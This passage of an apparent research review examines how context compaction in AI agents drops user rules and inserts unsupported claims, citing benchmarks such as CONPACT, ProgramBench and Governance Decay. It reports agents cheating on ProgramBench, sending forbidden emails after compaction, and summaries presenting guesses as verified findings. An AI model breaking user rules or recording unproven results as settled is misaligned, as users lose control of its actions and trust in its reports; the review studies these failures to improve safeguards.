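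Keeping only the last five turns preserved 17.5% of the constraints, even though the issue came at the very beginning, because the agent had restated those constraints while working. The summarizers presumably benefited from such restatements too, so they may have picked up even fewer constraints from the issue alone.

### Effective retention

Retention concerns the text of the summary. Wang and colleagues also wanted to know how much of an instruction's influence on the model survived, so they followed each summary with a test question that had one compliant and one non-compliant answer. The raw share of compliant answers is misleading, because a model often picks the compliant answer without having any rule. They correct for this with a measure called effective retention:

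$$ER = \frac{\bar{c}_{\text{comp}} - \bar{c}_{\text{full}}}{\bar{c}_{\text{ub}} - \bar{c}_{\text{full}}}$$

Here $\bar{c}_{\text{comp}}$ is the compliance rate after compaction, and $\bar{c}_{\text{full}}$ is the rate with the full history but without the rule. The upper bound, $\bar{c}_{\text{ub}}$, is the rate when the rule is placed between the summary and the question.

Suppose a user's rule is that they must see a draft before any email goes out. Out of 100 test questions, the model chooses to show a draft 40 times without the rule, 90 times with the rule right before the question, and 50 times after compaction. Effective retention is then $(50 - 40)/(90 - 40) = 0.2$. After compaction, the rule has only a fifth of the effect it has right before the question, even though half of the answers still comply.

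In the real data from the tool-use scenario, compliance for gpt-oss-120b with Anthropic's prompt was 58.5% after compaction, compared with 46.1% without the rule and 98.3% at the upper bound. Effective retention was therefore 23.8%, fairly close to the 18.5% of summaries that stated the rule.

Wang and colleagues describe a value of 1 as lossless, but even an agent without compaction could not reach it. With the full history intact and the rule in its original place, compliance in this scenario was only 65.1%, which gives about 36% in the same formula. Much of the gap between 23.8% and 100% therefore comes from the model's trouble following a rule 100,000 tokens back rather than from the summary.

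Very low values are also hard to interpret. The two methods that retained almost no instructions still had effective retention of 2.7% to 7.8%, probably because the baseline uses the full history, and shortening a history can change the model's answers even when no rule is involved.

### Constraints in real coding sessions

Salle and colleagues found a much higher figure in real coding sessions. They took 44 sessions with at least one compaction from the SWE-chat collection. Claude Sonnet 5 read each conversation up to a compaction and extracted every explicit user instruction still in force, 269 in all. Using only the next summary, it then judged whether an agent given nothing else would still know about each one.

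The summaries dropped 19% of the constraints, or 24.5% according to a second judge, GPT-5.6 Sol. The loss varied widely by type of constraint. The summaries dropped 6.2% of feature requirements, which specify what to build, but 35.9% of process instructions, such as pausing for review between phases, and 36.8% of scope exclusions, such as leaving a certain file alone. These percentages come from small samples (the 35.9% is 14 of 39 instructions), but the second judge also found that the summaries dropped feature requirements least often and the other two types much more often.

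The 81% here does not contradict the 17% in CONPACT, because the two figures were measured under different conditions. CONPACT's instructions were unrelated to the surrounding work and appeared only in the first message. The real users in SWE-chat gave their constraints at any point in the session, and more than a third of these constraints concerned what the agent was building. The summarizers also differed. The SWE-chat sessions came from Claude Code, whereas CONPACT tested mostly small open-weight models and two methods that write no summary.

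Judging was also more lenient in SWE-chat. CONPACT's judge required the summary to state the instruction, while Salle and colleagues' judge accepted a summary that clearly implied it. A description of a half-built feature will often imply what the user required of it, but is less likely to imply that the user wanted to review the work between phases.

In CONPACT, the open-weight summarizers lost more than 70% of the 126 constraints from GitHub, although these were real and belonged to the work at hand. GPT-5.4-mini with the Pi prompt retained 98% of the instructions planted in research histories. Whether a constraint is real or planted therefore does not by itself determine how well it is retained. The summarizing model and its prompt probably account for much of the gap. Settling this would require running the same summarizers on both sets of data, which neither team did.

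### Do summaries drop rules because they serve the task?

Salle and colleagues suggest that the pattern in SWE-chat arises because a model writing a summary concentrates on what it needs to continue the task. This includes the feature requirements but not the instructions about which files to leave alone, which it needs only to continue correctly. Wang and colleagues likewise describe summarizers as prioritizing the continuity of the task.

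Summaries can omit constraints even when the prompt requests them, so the prompt's wording isn't the whole cause. OpenCode's prompt includes a request for "constraints, or preferences that should persist". Salle and colleagues used it for agents that had to rebuild existing programs from scratch under three rules: no copying of the original, no internet access, and an original implementation. On average, the first summary omitted about one of the three rules, and repeated compaction then made the losses worse.

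Wang and colleagues tested the effect of the request by adding an instruction to preserve every lasting requirement to Anthropic's default prompt and changing nothing else. In the chat histories, the share of instructions retained rose from 1.3% to 24.8% with gpt-oss-120b and from 3.3% to 37.6% with Qwen3-30B. These are large gains, so the purpose given in the prompt matters, but more than 60% of the instructions were still lost with both models.

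The explanation could still hold in another form, as a habit from training that a sentence in the prompt only partly overrides. This version is harder to test, but it fits the differences between models under OpenCode's prompt, where summaries by GPT-5.3-Codex omitted an average of 2.73 of the three rules over whole runs and those by Claude Opus 4.6 omitted 0.51. Salle and colleagues also suggest that in these runs, an agent already doing something forbidden may have little incentive to restate the rule against it. This is less plausible for CONPACT's planted instructions, which Wang and colleagues added to finished histories, so no agent had knowingly broken them.

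A focus on the task does not explain why position matters, however. An instruction to use metric units is equally unnecessary for continuing the work wherever it appears, yet moving it from the first message to the last more than doubled retention with gpt-oss-120b and the Pi prompt. This looks more like a failure to find the instruction in a long text. The gain from an explicit request fits both explanations, since a request could make the model value rules more or search harder for them. A small model that read only the user's messages, one at a time, and listed the rules in them retained 90.3% in the same chat histories, so most of the instructions were not hard to recognize on their own.

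Some of the loss may also occur because it is unclear whether a rule still applies. In one of the wording tests, adding "For the rest of this session" doubled retention, although the phrase adds nothing to what the rule forbids.

Repetition could explain part of the pattern in SWE-chat. While an agent builds a feature, it repeatedly mentions the requirements in its plans, code and progress reports. An agent that obeys an order to leave a file alone may never mention that file again. The summarizer's input then contains the feature requirement many times but the exclusion only once. CONPACT showed that repetition raises retention even when the instruction stays the same, so the summaries might favour feature requirements even if the model doesn't judge them more useful. Salle and colleagues did not compare constraints that came up equally often, so their data can't separate the two explanations.

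## Repeated summaries and altered facts

In a long session, the harness compacts the history many times, and the model writes each new summary from the previous one plus what has happened since. If one summary omits a rule, the rule is usually lost for the rest of the session. The model can also change a fact while rewriting it, for instance by recording a guess as a finding, and the agent may then act on the changed version.

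### Why losses compound

Let $S_k$ be the summary from the $k$-th compaction and $H_k$ the part of the history added since the previous one. Then

$$S_k = C(S_{k-1}, H_k)$$

After the first compaction, the summarizer $C$ no longer receives the original conversation, so a missing rule can return only if something in $H_k$ restates it. Without a restatement, the chance that the rule survives $n$ compactions is

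$$P(\text{rule in } S_n) = r_1 \times r_2 \times \cdots \times r_n$$

where $r_k$ is the chance that compaction $k$ keeps a rule that was still there. Small losses add up quickly. If every compaction keeps a rule with a probability of 95%, the rule has a 60% chance of surviving ten compactions and a 21% chance of surviving thirty.

A rule that has survived several rounds of summarizing is no safer in the next one. *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (Min and Chen, 2026) reproduces OpenClaw's current default prompt, which instructs the model to "re-distill" the previous summary together with the new messages and to prune stale details from that summary "instead of preserving it verbatim". A standing instruction that hasn't come up for several hours may well look stale.

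Salle and colleagues varied the length at which OpenCode compacts the history. GPT-5.4 went through about 2 compactions per run with a limit of 380,000 tokens and about 15 with a limit of 160,000, but its task scores hardly changed. A developer who chooses the limit by comparing scores would therefore not notice that the lower one gives the model many more chances to drop a rule.

### The Compaction Cliff

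For *The Compaction Cliff in Long-Running AI Agent Memory*, Zerhoudi, Mitrović and Granitzer (2026) collected 20 agent configurations from public GitHub repositories. Developers use these files to write down an agent's rules, commands and background facts. Claude Sonnet 4.6 compressed each file five times in a row using Claude Code's compaction command, with a target of half the length each time. After one round, 53% of the safety rules were left, and after five rounds, 10%, a decline the researchers call the Compaction Cliff.

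If every rule had the same 53% chance in every round, regardless of what happened before, the share left after five rounds would be

$$0.53^5 \approx 0.042$$

or about 4%. The measured share is more than twice that. To get from 53% to 10% in four further rounds, each round must have kept about 66% of the rules that were still there.

The most likely reason is that some rules survive more easily than others, perhaps because of their wording or position, so the first round removes mostly the rules that are easily lost. Suppose half of the rules have a 72% chance of surviving each round and the other half have a 34% chance. On average, 53% of the rules would survive the first round, and 10% would remain after the fifth, nearly all from the half with the higher chance. If rules do differ in this way, the average doesn't reliably predict how long any single rule will last. A rule with a 34% chance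 per round would have less than a 1% chance of lasting all five. The later rounds also started from shorter texts, which may have helped, because Wang and colleagues had found that summaries of shorter histories keep more instructions. With only 20 configurations, chance may also account for part of the gap.

Although the prompt told the model to "keep every safety rule and procedural command verbatim", Sonnet 4.6 kept 83% of the commands but only 53% of the rules in a single round. Three other models kept between 45% and 52% of the rules under the same instruction. On a larger set of 50 configurations, keeping only the beginning of each file preserved 50% of the rules and keeping only the end preserved 58%, so the summarizers did no better than simple truncation. Lack of room does not explain the decline, because 96% of the rules survived the same five rounds when Zerhoudi and colleagues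 labelled them in advance and copied them word for word.

The exact percentages are less certain than the decline. The scoring program counted a rule as preserved if its key terms were still in the text, but human annotators who checked a sample judged that 28% of the items the program had passed were weakened, typically because a qualifier was missing. The researchers also truncated overlong summaries to the target length before scoring them, so any rule near the end counted as lost, which may have made the summaries look worse than they were. The paper is also inconsistent about survival after one round, which its discussion of limitations puts at 19–42% for the same four models.

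### Three rules on ProgramBench

Salle and colleagues tracked rules through many more compactions on ProgramBench, the test in which agents rebuild existing programs under three rules against cheating. On average, the first summary lacked 0.92 of the three rules, the tenth lacked 1.93, the fifteenth 2.41 and the thirtieth 2.65. Few runs lasted beyond 28 compactions, so the last figure is the least reliable.

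This decline is also slower than it would be if each summary dropped the remaining rules at the same rate as the first. At that rate, an average of 2.92 of the three rules would have been missing by the tenth summary. Much of the variation in how long the rules last here comes from the model that writes the summary. The last column of the table gives the average number of compactions per run across the researchers' three benchmarks, with the limit set at 160,000 tokens.

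| Model | Rules missing per summary (of 3) | Summaries missing at least one | Summaries missing all three | Compactions per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 2.73 | 99% | 80% | 27.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.76 | 90% | 25% | 15.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.51 | 43% | 0% | 4.9 |

The models that dropped the most rules also went through the most compactions, so the thirtieth summaries probably come mainly from the two GPT models, while the first summaries come from all three. This change in the mix of models, rather than compounding, may explain part of the rise from 0.92 to 2.65. The two effects can't be separated using the averages alone.

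The counts look sound. Claude Sonnet 5 judged each summary separately and accepted any wording that restated a rule. One researcher then labelled 110 summaries without seeing the model's verdicts. In 16 of the 21 disagreements, the model had accepted a rule the researcher considered missing, so the true losses may be slightly larger.

Task scores gave little warning. GPT-5.4 did as well in runs with 16 or more compactions as in runs with few, although GPT-5.3-Codex lost about 10 points. An agent that has forgotten what it was building can open its own source files and find out, which amounts to restating the lost facts. The three rules were only in the user's first message, so nothing restated them. (A missing rule is also not the same as a broken one, and most of the Claude Opus 4.6 runs that cheated had done so before their first compaction.)

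### Summary entries without a source

Besides losing facts, a summary can add claims that were never in the history. Min and Chen collected the compaction prompts of widely used agent systems and found that 21 of 29 ask for decisions or next steps. To supply these, the model has to work out what the task requires. Its conclusions then appear in the same list as facts from tool outputs, and the agent cannot tell them apart.

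Min and Chen studied this with OpenClaw's summarizer on AppWorld, a set of tasks in simulated apps such as messaging and payments. GPT-5.6 Luna acted as both agent and summarizer and attempted 90 tasks three times each. The researchers split the resulting 667 summaries into 26,881 entries. For each entry, a model called Jev estimated the probability that it contained information from a tool output or the previous summary. They called an entry unsupported if the estimate was below 0.5.

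| Section of the summary | Entries | Unsupported |
|---|---|---|
| Exact identifiers | 14,444 | 3.4% |
| Constraints and rules | 4,183 | 11.1% |
| Decisions | 4,270 | 21.0% |
| Open to-dos | 2,600 | 67.7% |
| Pending user requests | 1,384 | 86.1% |
| All | 26,881 | 17.9% |

An "unsupported" entry can be true. The user's instruction doesn't count as a source, so an entry that restates it perfectly is still unsupported. This explains much of the 86.1%, because OpenClaw always puts the task at the top of the pending requests. When Min and Chen checked accuracy, 90.6% of the unsupported entries were correct, compared with 92.2% of the supported ones.

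Some of the wrong summary entries did matter, however. The agent failed in 44 of the 270 runs. Min and Chen set aside nine because the task's reference solution was faulty, and had language models trace the other 35 back from the failed check to the action responsible. In 29 of the 35, the agent took that action to carry out a specific summary entry. Of these 29 entries, 22 had no support in any tool output, 3 contradicted a tool output, and 4 were supported.

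In 15 of the runs, the summary changed the meaning of the task. One user asked the agent to reply to a friend with movie titles "as per their request". The summary weakened this instruction to "Send Leslie the comma-separated movie list by text message", and the agent sent every title it had found, including those the friend hadn't asked for. In five other runs, the summary added an output that the task hadn't requested. For a task that only required a refund, it added a to-do to report the resulting transaction, and the agent submitted a transaction number when the task expected no answer. Three summaries contained a wrong fact, such as a payment of \$531.00 that did not match the transactions the agent had retrieved.

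The user's original instruction stayed in the context word for word throughout these runs, but the agent acted on an altered version a few lines further down. An investigator who searches the decision state for the original instruction would find it and might conclude that the agent ignored it, without noticing the altered version that the agent followed.

The tracing does not show that the entries caused the failures. The same model wrote the summaries and chose the actions, so it might have misread the task in the same way without a summary. On a separate set of AppWorld tasks, GPT-5.6 Luna failed in 23.2% of runs with OpenClaw's summaries and in 15.9% with the full history. So many of the traced failures might have happened anyway. The 35 runs are also not independent, because 9 come from variants of a single task. When each combination of task template and failure type is counted once,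 15 of 19 cases followed a summary entry.

### Filtering out unsupported entries

Min and Chen's remedy is a filter that deletes unsupported entries before the agent receives the summary. After the summarizer has written its draft, the filter splits it into entries and runs a keyword search for each one through the tool outputs that the summary is about to replace. Jev then receives all the entries together with the passages found, the previous summary and the latest step, and gives each entry $b$ a probability $p(b)$ of having a source. With $\tilde{S}_k$ for the draft, the final summary is

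$$S_k = \{\, b \in \tilde{S}_k : p(b) \ge 0.5 \,\}$$

The filter doesn't rewrite anything, so the remaining entries are exactly as the summarizer wrote them.

The filter has to run at every compaction because the model keeps producing new conclusions. Each summary contained around four unsupported decisions and to-dos, but only about a fifth of these reappeared in the next summary. The filter also has to run each time because the previous summary counts as a source, so an invented entry left in $S_1$ would count as supported when the model repeated it in $S_2$. This can still happen if Jev passes an invented entry once.

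The table shows the share of tasks that the agent solved in all three runs. OfficeBench consists of office tasks involving documents, spreadsheets and email.

| Tasks and model | OpenClaw's summaries | With the filter | Full history |
|---|---|---|---|
| AppWorld, GPT-5.6 Luna | 64.3% | 73.2% | 78.6% |
| AppWorld, MiniMax-M3 | 55.4% | 62.5% | 73.8% |
| OfficeBench, GPT-5.6 Luna | 68.4% | 73.7% | 75.8% |
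| OfficeBench, MiniMax-M3 | 74.7% | 76.8% | 72.6% |

The filter removed between 13% and 21% of the entries and cost less than \$0.002 per task. On AppWorld, it recovered a good part of the reliability lost to compaction. The evidence from OfficeBench is weaker, since the smallest gain was two tasks out of 95, and in that setting the average success rate over all runs fell by one percentage point. When the summarizing model judged its own entries, results in three of the four settings were worse than with no filter.

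The filter checks where an entry came from, not whether it is true, so it would have kept the four supported entries that led agents to fail. It also deletes useful entries, such as a note that a text message should go only to newly registered recipients. GPT-5.6 Luna recovered this restriction from the original instruction, but MiniMax-M3 did not and failed in two of its three runs.

The filter, as tested, could delete standing instructions from a summary. If a user had said "do not delete release artifacts unless verification Z succeeds" earlier in the conversation and the summary restated this faithfully, the entry would have no source in any tool output, so the filter might delete it. The agent could not lose its only copy of a rule this way in Min and Chen's tests, because the user's only instruction stayed in the context. They acknowledge that longer conversations would require treating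 the user's earlier messages as a source, which they have not tried.

Hermes, another agent system, uses a simpler method. It puts a notice above every summary with the instruction to treat the text "as background reference, NOT as active instructions". This may discourage an agent from carrying out invented tasks, but it applies equally to a user's rule that survives only in the summary.

### When a guess becomes a finding

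Min and Chen studied failures after they had happened, while Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested in *CompAct-Bench* how well an agent can continue from summaries written by different models. They selected 200 tasks that an agent had solved in three out of three runs with its full history: 79 web searches, 96 software issues and 25 office tasks. They stopped one successful run of each task after 25%, 50% or 75% of its steps and had the model under test condense the history to about a tenth of its length. The same agent then resumed with the original instruction and the summary. It could take no more actions than the successful run had taken after the stopping point.

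The agent finished 56.7% of the tasks on average across twelve summarizing models. It finished 68.5% with summaries by Claude Opus 5, the best of the twelve, and 46.0% with those by Doubao Seed 2.1 Pro, the weakest. The fall from 100% somewhat exaggerates the damage, because an agent that solves a task three times in a row might still fail a fourth time, and the cap on actions leaves no room for extra steps. The differences between summarizers are more informative because the agent, the tasks and the cap were the same for all of them. Each run contained only one compaction, so the results don't show how such errors build up.

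Chen and colleagues examined the summaries in the failed continuations and found that they presented an open question as settled about as often as they omitted something critical. The rates were 56.7% and 47.8% when the agent had stopped early with a wrong result, and 46.0% and 48.8% when it had run out of actions. Repeated work was 18 percentage points more common when the summary had omitted something critical. These figures cover only failures, so they don't show how often agents succeed despite the same errors.

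One search task shows the change in certainty step by step. The agent had to name a girls' school that merged with a boys' school in the 1990s to form a new school with a Latin name. Just before the compaction, a search found Emmanuel College in Warrnambool, Australia, which opened in 1991 after such a merger, but "Emmanuel" is Hebrew. In the original run, the agent did not accept this candidate, and 31 actions later it gave the correct answer, a convent school that had become part of Veritas College in South Africa.

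GLM 5.3 Flash summarized the same history under the heading "Answer Identified" and described the name as Latin-derived. The agent announced a final check and submitted the wrong girls' school after two actions. Doubao Seed 2.1 Pro's summary also presented the answer as settled, with the same result. Kimi K3 and GPT-5.6-Sol noted in their summaries that the name was Hebrew. With these summaries, the agent looked further and rejected a second candidate because it had come from three schools rather than two, but about twenty actions later it submitted that candidate's girls' school anyway. The agent succeeded most of the time with only two of the twelve summaries, both of which left the question open. One of these successes is doubtful because the agent found a web page that reproduced the test question.

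All twelve summaries also repeated an assumption that the school was in a gold-rush town, although the question doesn't mention gold. The agent had tried the phrase in its early searches, and the summarizers treated it as part of the task.

An unproven inference can be harmless if the summary labels it as unproven. In another search, the agent had found no answer after 145 rounds. While summarizing them, GPT-5.6-Sol noticed a promising article in an old search result that the agent had never opened. It recorded the article as a probable solution that "still needs confirmation" but got the volume, year and page numbers wrong. The agent looked up the article, corrected the details and had the right answer after three actions, whereas the original run had needed 49 more.

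An agent can also violate a standing instruction that survives word for word if a summary records an expectation as a fact. Suppose an agent must not delete the release artifacts until verification Z passes. It notes that Z should pass once a server is back, but the summary records that Z passed. The agent can then delete the artifacts, and its decision state will show that it followed the rule.

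How much harm a bad summary does depends on what the agent can still look up. In the search tasks, the success rate was 52.9% when compaction came a quarter of the way through and 34.6% when it came three quarters of the way through, because by then more of the findings existed only in the history. In the software tasks, the success rate rose from 64.0% to 86.1%, because the agent's earlier edits were still in the repository. Chen and colleagues also had the agent resume software tasks from the edited files without a summary. At the three-quarter mark, it solved 71.9% without a summary and 86.1% with one, so the summary still helped. At the one-quarter mark, it solved 66.7% without a summary, slightly more than the 64.0% it solved with one.

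## Facts kept outside the context: files, retrieval and hand-offs

A coding agent's edits survive compaction because they are in the repository as well as in the conversation. Saving other information to external memory protects it in the same way. But saved text can influence an action only if it is back in the model's context when the model chooses that action, so an agent can act without a fact that is still stored on disk.

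### From MemGPT to project instruction files

*MemGPT* (Packer, Wooders and colleagues, 2023) borrowed its design from operating systems, which move data between a computer's small main memory and its much larger disk. *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) calls MemGPT the foundational work in this area and says it later became the Letta platform.

In MemGPT, the model's context consists of fixed instructions, a notepad for key facts and a queue of recent messages. The harness also copies every message into a database. When the context is about 70% full, the harness inserts a warning so that the model can save important details to the notepad or to an archive. When the context is full, the harness removes messages from the queue, for example half a window's worth, and updates a running summary to include them. The removed messages stay in the database indefinitely, but the model can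 read them only by calling a search function.

Packer and colleagues tested this with questions about earlier conversations. GPT-4 answered 32.1% correctly from a summary of those conversations and 92.5% when it could search the full record. Each question referred explicitly to an earlier conversation, so the model had a cue to search. When a standing instruction applies to a new request, the request often contains no such cue. A user who asks for a cleanup may not mention the rule that restricts it, and an agent that has lost the rule has no particular reason to search for one.

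Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project* explains that the coding agent Claude Code stores its memory in ordinary text files. Users write instructions in files named CLAUDE.md, and the model keeps its own notes in a separate folder. At the start of each session, the harness loads the project's main CLAUDE.md and an index of the model's notes. The notes themselves stay on disk until the model opens them.

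The harness rereads the main CLAUDE.md after compaction, but not the rules for particular folders or file types. According to Anthropic, these rules enter the conversation when the agent reads or edits a matching file, and compaction then summarizes them away with everything else. They come back when the agent next opens a matching file. If the agent instead deletes the whole folder with a single command, the rule that protects the folder might not be in the context.

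### How a stored fact fails to arrive

Sometimes the agent never saves the fact to a file. In Claude Code, the model chooses what to save based on whether it would be useful in a future conversation. "Don't delete anything until I confirm" concerns the current session, so a model that follows this guidance might not save it. Saved facts can also be left out of the context. At the start of each session, the harness loads only the first 200 lines or 25KB of the memory index, whichever comes first, so the model doesn't receive entries beyond that limit at that point.

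An agent may never look up a stored fact. Chai and colleagues point out that frequent lookups add a lot of overhead, while rare ones leave the model with outdated context after its focus shifts. Their system, KVMEM, retrieves stored history at each step without waiting for the agent to search. It saves the internal values the model computed when it first read the history, then brings back the blocks that best match the current work. On long software tasks, a Qwen model succeeded in 48.4% of cases with KVMEM and 43.8% with compaction alone. KVMEM can still miss a rule if it ranks the block containing it too low.

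An item can also be out of date when the agent fetches it. A note from last week that verification Z succeeded may refer to an older build, and applying it to the current build would be misbinding. In the survey *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents*, Du (2026) warns that recalling outdated information can be worse than recalling nothing. Claude Code records when the model last changed a note, which helps the model judge the note's age but not whether it is still true.

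Finally, a search may return a fact without its conditions. Du notes that storing single sentences makes recall precise but can break up multi-step reasoning. If one record reads "the user approved deleting the artifacts" and the next reads "but only once Z succeeds", a search that returns only the first leaves out the condition, even though both records are intact.

### What an agent can look up again

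If compaction removes a file's contents from the context, the agent can open the file again. After compaction, Claude Code automatically rereads up to five recently changed files, though it gives only the path of any file over 5,000 tokens. But if a user's prohibition or a count of failed attempts existed only in the conversation, the agent has no file to reopen.

Liu (2026), in *What Does Context Compression Cost an Agent?*, tested how agents behave when they lose information of either type. The agent had to complete ten tasks in a simulated project within 24 turns, each consisting of one model response and any tool calls in it. Three tools let it look up tasks, dependencies and resources, and repeat those lookups at any time. A fourth tool executed a task. The agent discovered other constraints only when an execution failed, and after that they were recorded only in the history. For example,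 one task might have to follow another, or fail a certain number of times before it succeeded.

Liu compared the full history with a sliding window that kept only the most recent turns, up to a fifth of the history's length. With the window, GPT-5.5's lookups rose from 21.0 to 63.9 per run, while the share of tasks it completed went from 80% to 85%. Lookups increased for all three models tested, in both an easier and a harder version of the environment. Five of these six increases were statistically significant, but none of the six changes in the share of tasks completed was significant.

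On completion rate alone, the sliding window therefore looked slightly better for GPT-5.5, although it tripled the lookups. The extra lookups did GPT-5.5 little harm because the limit applied to turns, and a model can make several tool calls in one turn. It made about 82 calls per run with the window and 39 without it, all within 24 turns. DeepSeek's completion rate fell significantly, from 83% to 66%, but only when the window shrank to a tenth of the history. When the window was a fifth of the history, its lookups had already risen from 22.2 to 55.1 and its completion rate had fallen by 11 points. That drop was not significant, but with ten simulated projects per condition, the tests could easily miss a real one.

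Liu then put the missing facts back at the end of the shortened context. The table shows the results for DeepSeek in the harder version.

| Context | Tasks completed | Tool calls per run |
|---|---|---|
| Full history | 86% | 38.8 |
| Sliding window | 66% | 72.9 |
| Window plus facts the agent could look up | 80% | 35.8 |
| Window plus facts found only in the history | 78% | 69.0 |

Restoring the facts that the agent could look up cut tool calls by about half, which is more than the window had added. Restoring the history-only facts raised completion by 12 points but saved only about four calls. One explanation in the paper is that the agent had no way to look these facts up, so it carried on without them. This fits the results better than Liu's other suggestion, that losing these facts makes the agent recheck everything else, because restoring them should then have saved more calls.

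An unusual number of lookups may therefore reveal that an agent has lost its place in the task, but probably not that it has lost a standing instruction such as a prohibition. In Liu's environment, an agent can presumably also rediscover a constraint by attempting the task and failing again. But if an agent forgets that the user forbade deleting mail, trying to delete it won't reveal the prohibition, because the mailbox will still allow the deletion.

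The text that replaced the missing turns also mattered. When a program listed the facts observed in those turns, within the same length limit as the window, DeepSeek completed 83% of tasks with 39.0 calls. In a later test, Liu took the facts in such a list that the agent could look up again and replaced them with invented ones about tasks that didn't exist. DeepSeek's lookups rose by 57%, to more than it made with no list, and its completion rate again did not change significantly. GPT-5.5 also made more lookups with the invented facts, but not more than with no list. Because the entries were invented rather than outdated, this supports Du's warning about stale recall only indirectly.

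The effect also depends on the environment. In ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, the sliding window caused no extra lookups. Liu attributes this to the agent's ability to observe the room again. However, the agent completed only about a tenth of the tasks with either context, so this is a weak test.

### Saving the whole history to a file

Summaries can omit facts, so one remedy is to keep the original too. Salle and colleagues tried this with OpenCode. Before each compaction, the harness wrote the full message history to a file, and the summary included the file's location.

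On PaperBench, where agents replicate machine-learning papers, saving the history did not beat ordinary summaries for any model. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 scored about the same with either method, while GPT-5.3-Codex scored 0.38 with summaries and about 0.24 with the saved history. These scores come from three papers with two runs each, so chance may explain part of the drop.

A saved history has the same weakness as MemGPT's database, because the agent has to know that something is missing before it will search. Reading the whole file back would be impractical. Compaction took place at 160,000 tokens in this comparison, so the file would have nearly filled the space just freed. The scores measure the quality of the replication, so they don't show whether the agents opened the file or whether a saved history helps an agent follow a user's rules.

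### Why ranking by relevance can miss a rule

A memory search typically scores every stored item by how well it matches a query and returns the $k$ highest-scoring items. The score may reflect shared words or similar meaning. An agent that is running out of disk space might search for "large old files in the build folder" and get back logs and notes from earlier cleanups. The search could miss the rule about release artifacts, which applies to the files the agent is about to delete but mentions neither disk space nor old files. Du observes that an agent's latest input is often a poor query, and that the most similar records may not be the most useful.

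Zerhoudi and colleagues, who measured the Compaction Cliff, propose a search that handles rules separately. For a query $q$ and a store $K$, their TypeRetrieve returns

$$R_q = C_q \cup \text{top}_{\,k-|C_q|}(K \setminus C_q)$$

where $C_q$ contains every rule whose topic matches a topic of the query. These rules come first, however low their similarity score, and the best-matching other items fill the remaining places.

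To test it, they mixed 33 passages from a retailer's customer-service policy with 1,000 scientific documents and wrote 50 queries. A classifier labelled 22 of the passages as rules, and on average 12 of them applied to each query. The table gives the share of applicable rules among the top results.

| Search method | Top 5 | Top 20 | Top 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared words (BM25) | 32% | 43% | 49% |
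| Similar meaning (embeddings) | 34% | 67% | 91% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 choosing from 100 candidates | 34% | 61% | 73% |
| TypeRetrieve | 40% | 96% | 100% |

Zerhoudi and colleagues' abstract compares TypeRetrieve's 100% with Sonnet 4.6's 73%. This makes the advantage look larger than it is, because an ordinary search by meaning reached 91% with the same 50 places. The gap is wider with 20 places, at 96% against 67%. With 5 places, no method could exceed about 42%, because only 5 of the 12 rules fit.

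The 100% also follows almost directly from the set-up, because a rule counted as applicable if its topic label matched the query's, and TypeRetrieve selects rules by those same labels. The count left out any rule the classifier failed to recognize. Such misses may be common for rules phrased as statements of fact. In a separate test with rules such as "the patient is allergic to penicillin", the same classifier recognized only 52%, while a version that instead estimates whether removing a sentence could make some action unsafe recognized 90%.

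The test may also have been too easy for the ordinary searches, because a retailer's policy is easy to tell apart from scientific papers. A real agent's memory holds many records about the same project, and these can take up the few results a search returns, leaving out the rule.

### Splitting work among sub-agents

An agent can also avoid filling its context by delegating. The main agent writes a brief, and a sub-agent does the work in its own context window. According to Anthropic, only the sub-agent's summary and a little metadata come back in Claude Code. Long files the sub-agent reads therefore stay out of the main conversation, but information has to pass between the agents through a short brief and a short summary.

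The main agent's brief to a sub-agent can omit a rule, just as a summary can. If the brief reads only "clean up the build folder", the sub-agent starts without the rule about release artifacts and has no earlier conversation to search. It also doesn't receive the notes Claude Code has saved for the main conversation, unless it is a fork, a copy that inherits the whole conversation. When the sub-agent reports back, its summary may omit a qualification, such as that Z passed only on the old build.

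Zerhoudi and colleagues measured a related loss by splitting the instruction files of 200 agent configurations into parts, each with at most a quarter of the text. They counted a violation whenever a part contained an item covered by a rule but not the rule itself. Splitting by length produced at least one violation in 93% of configurations, with an average violation rate of 32%. Splitting at section headings reduced these figures to 40% and 13%.

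Their own method, TypeDecompose, copies each rule into every part where it applies. It produced no violations, which is expected because it enforces the same condition the test checks. The copies lengthened the text by 14.5% on average. Most configurations had no rule that applied everywhere, and the median increase was zero, but in the worst case the text more than tripled.

The experiment didn't use sub-agents, so the 93% doesn't measure how often delegated work breaks rules. A main agent might restate the relevant rule when it briefs a sub-agent, or the sub-agent might leave the protected files alone for other reasons. Salle and colleagues name delegation to sub-agents as an alternative to compaction but leave it to future work, so their results don't show whether delegation would have preserved more of ProgramBench's three rules.

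## When a missing fact changes what the agent does

An agent that has lost a rule doesn't necessarily break it. It may have no reason to do what the rule forbids, or it may hold back for some other reason. The chance of a violation depends on how often the rule is missing and on what the agent does with and without it:

$$P(\text{violation}) = P(\text{missing})\,P(\text{violation} \mid \text{missing}) + P(\text{present})\,P(\text{violation} \mid \text{present})$$

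The retention rates from CONPACT and similar tests estimate $P(\text{missing})$. In several experiments from 2026, agents that had lost the rule broke it in anywhere from none to all of the runs, depending on the setting.

### Governance Decay

In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) built agent sessions that all follow the same plan. An early message sets a rule, such as never sending email outside the company. Harmless tasks follow until the history exceeds its limit and the harness compacts it. The user then asks for something the rule forbids, such as an email to an outside lawyer. The request contains everything the agent needs to carry it out, so the agent can't fail for lack of information. A program checks whether the agent's tool call has the forbidden effect.

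Seven models attempted nine tasks three times under each of seven conditions, for a total of 1,323 episodes. Only 189 of these test ordinary compaction. The other conditions include the full history, no rule, and tests of attacks and a safeguard. Each model's result in the table comes from 27 episodes.

| Model | No rule given | Rule in full history | After compaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 37% | 0% | 59% |
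| Kimi-K2.5 | 48% | 0% | 59% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 56% | 0% | 41% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 48% | 0% | 30% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33% | 0% | 19% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 63% | 0% | 4% |
| GLM-5.1 | 44% | 0% | 0% |
| All | 47% | 0% | 30% |

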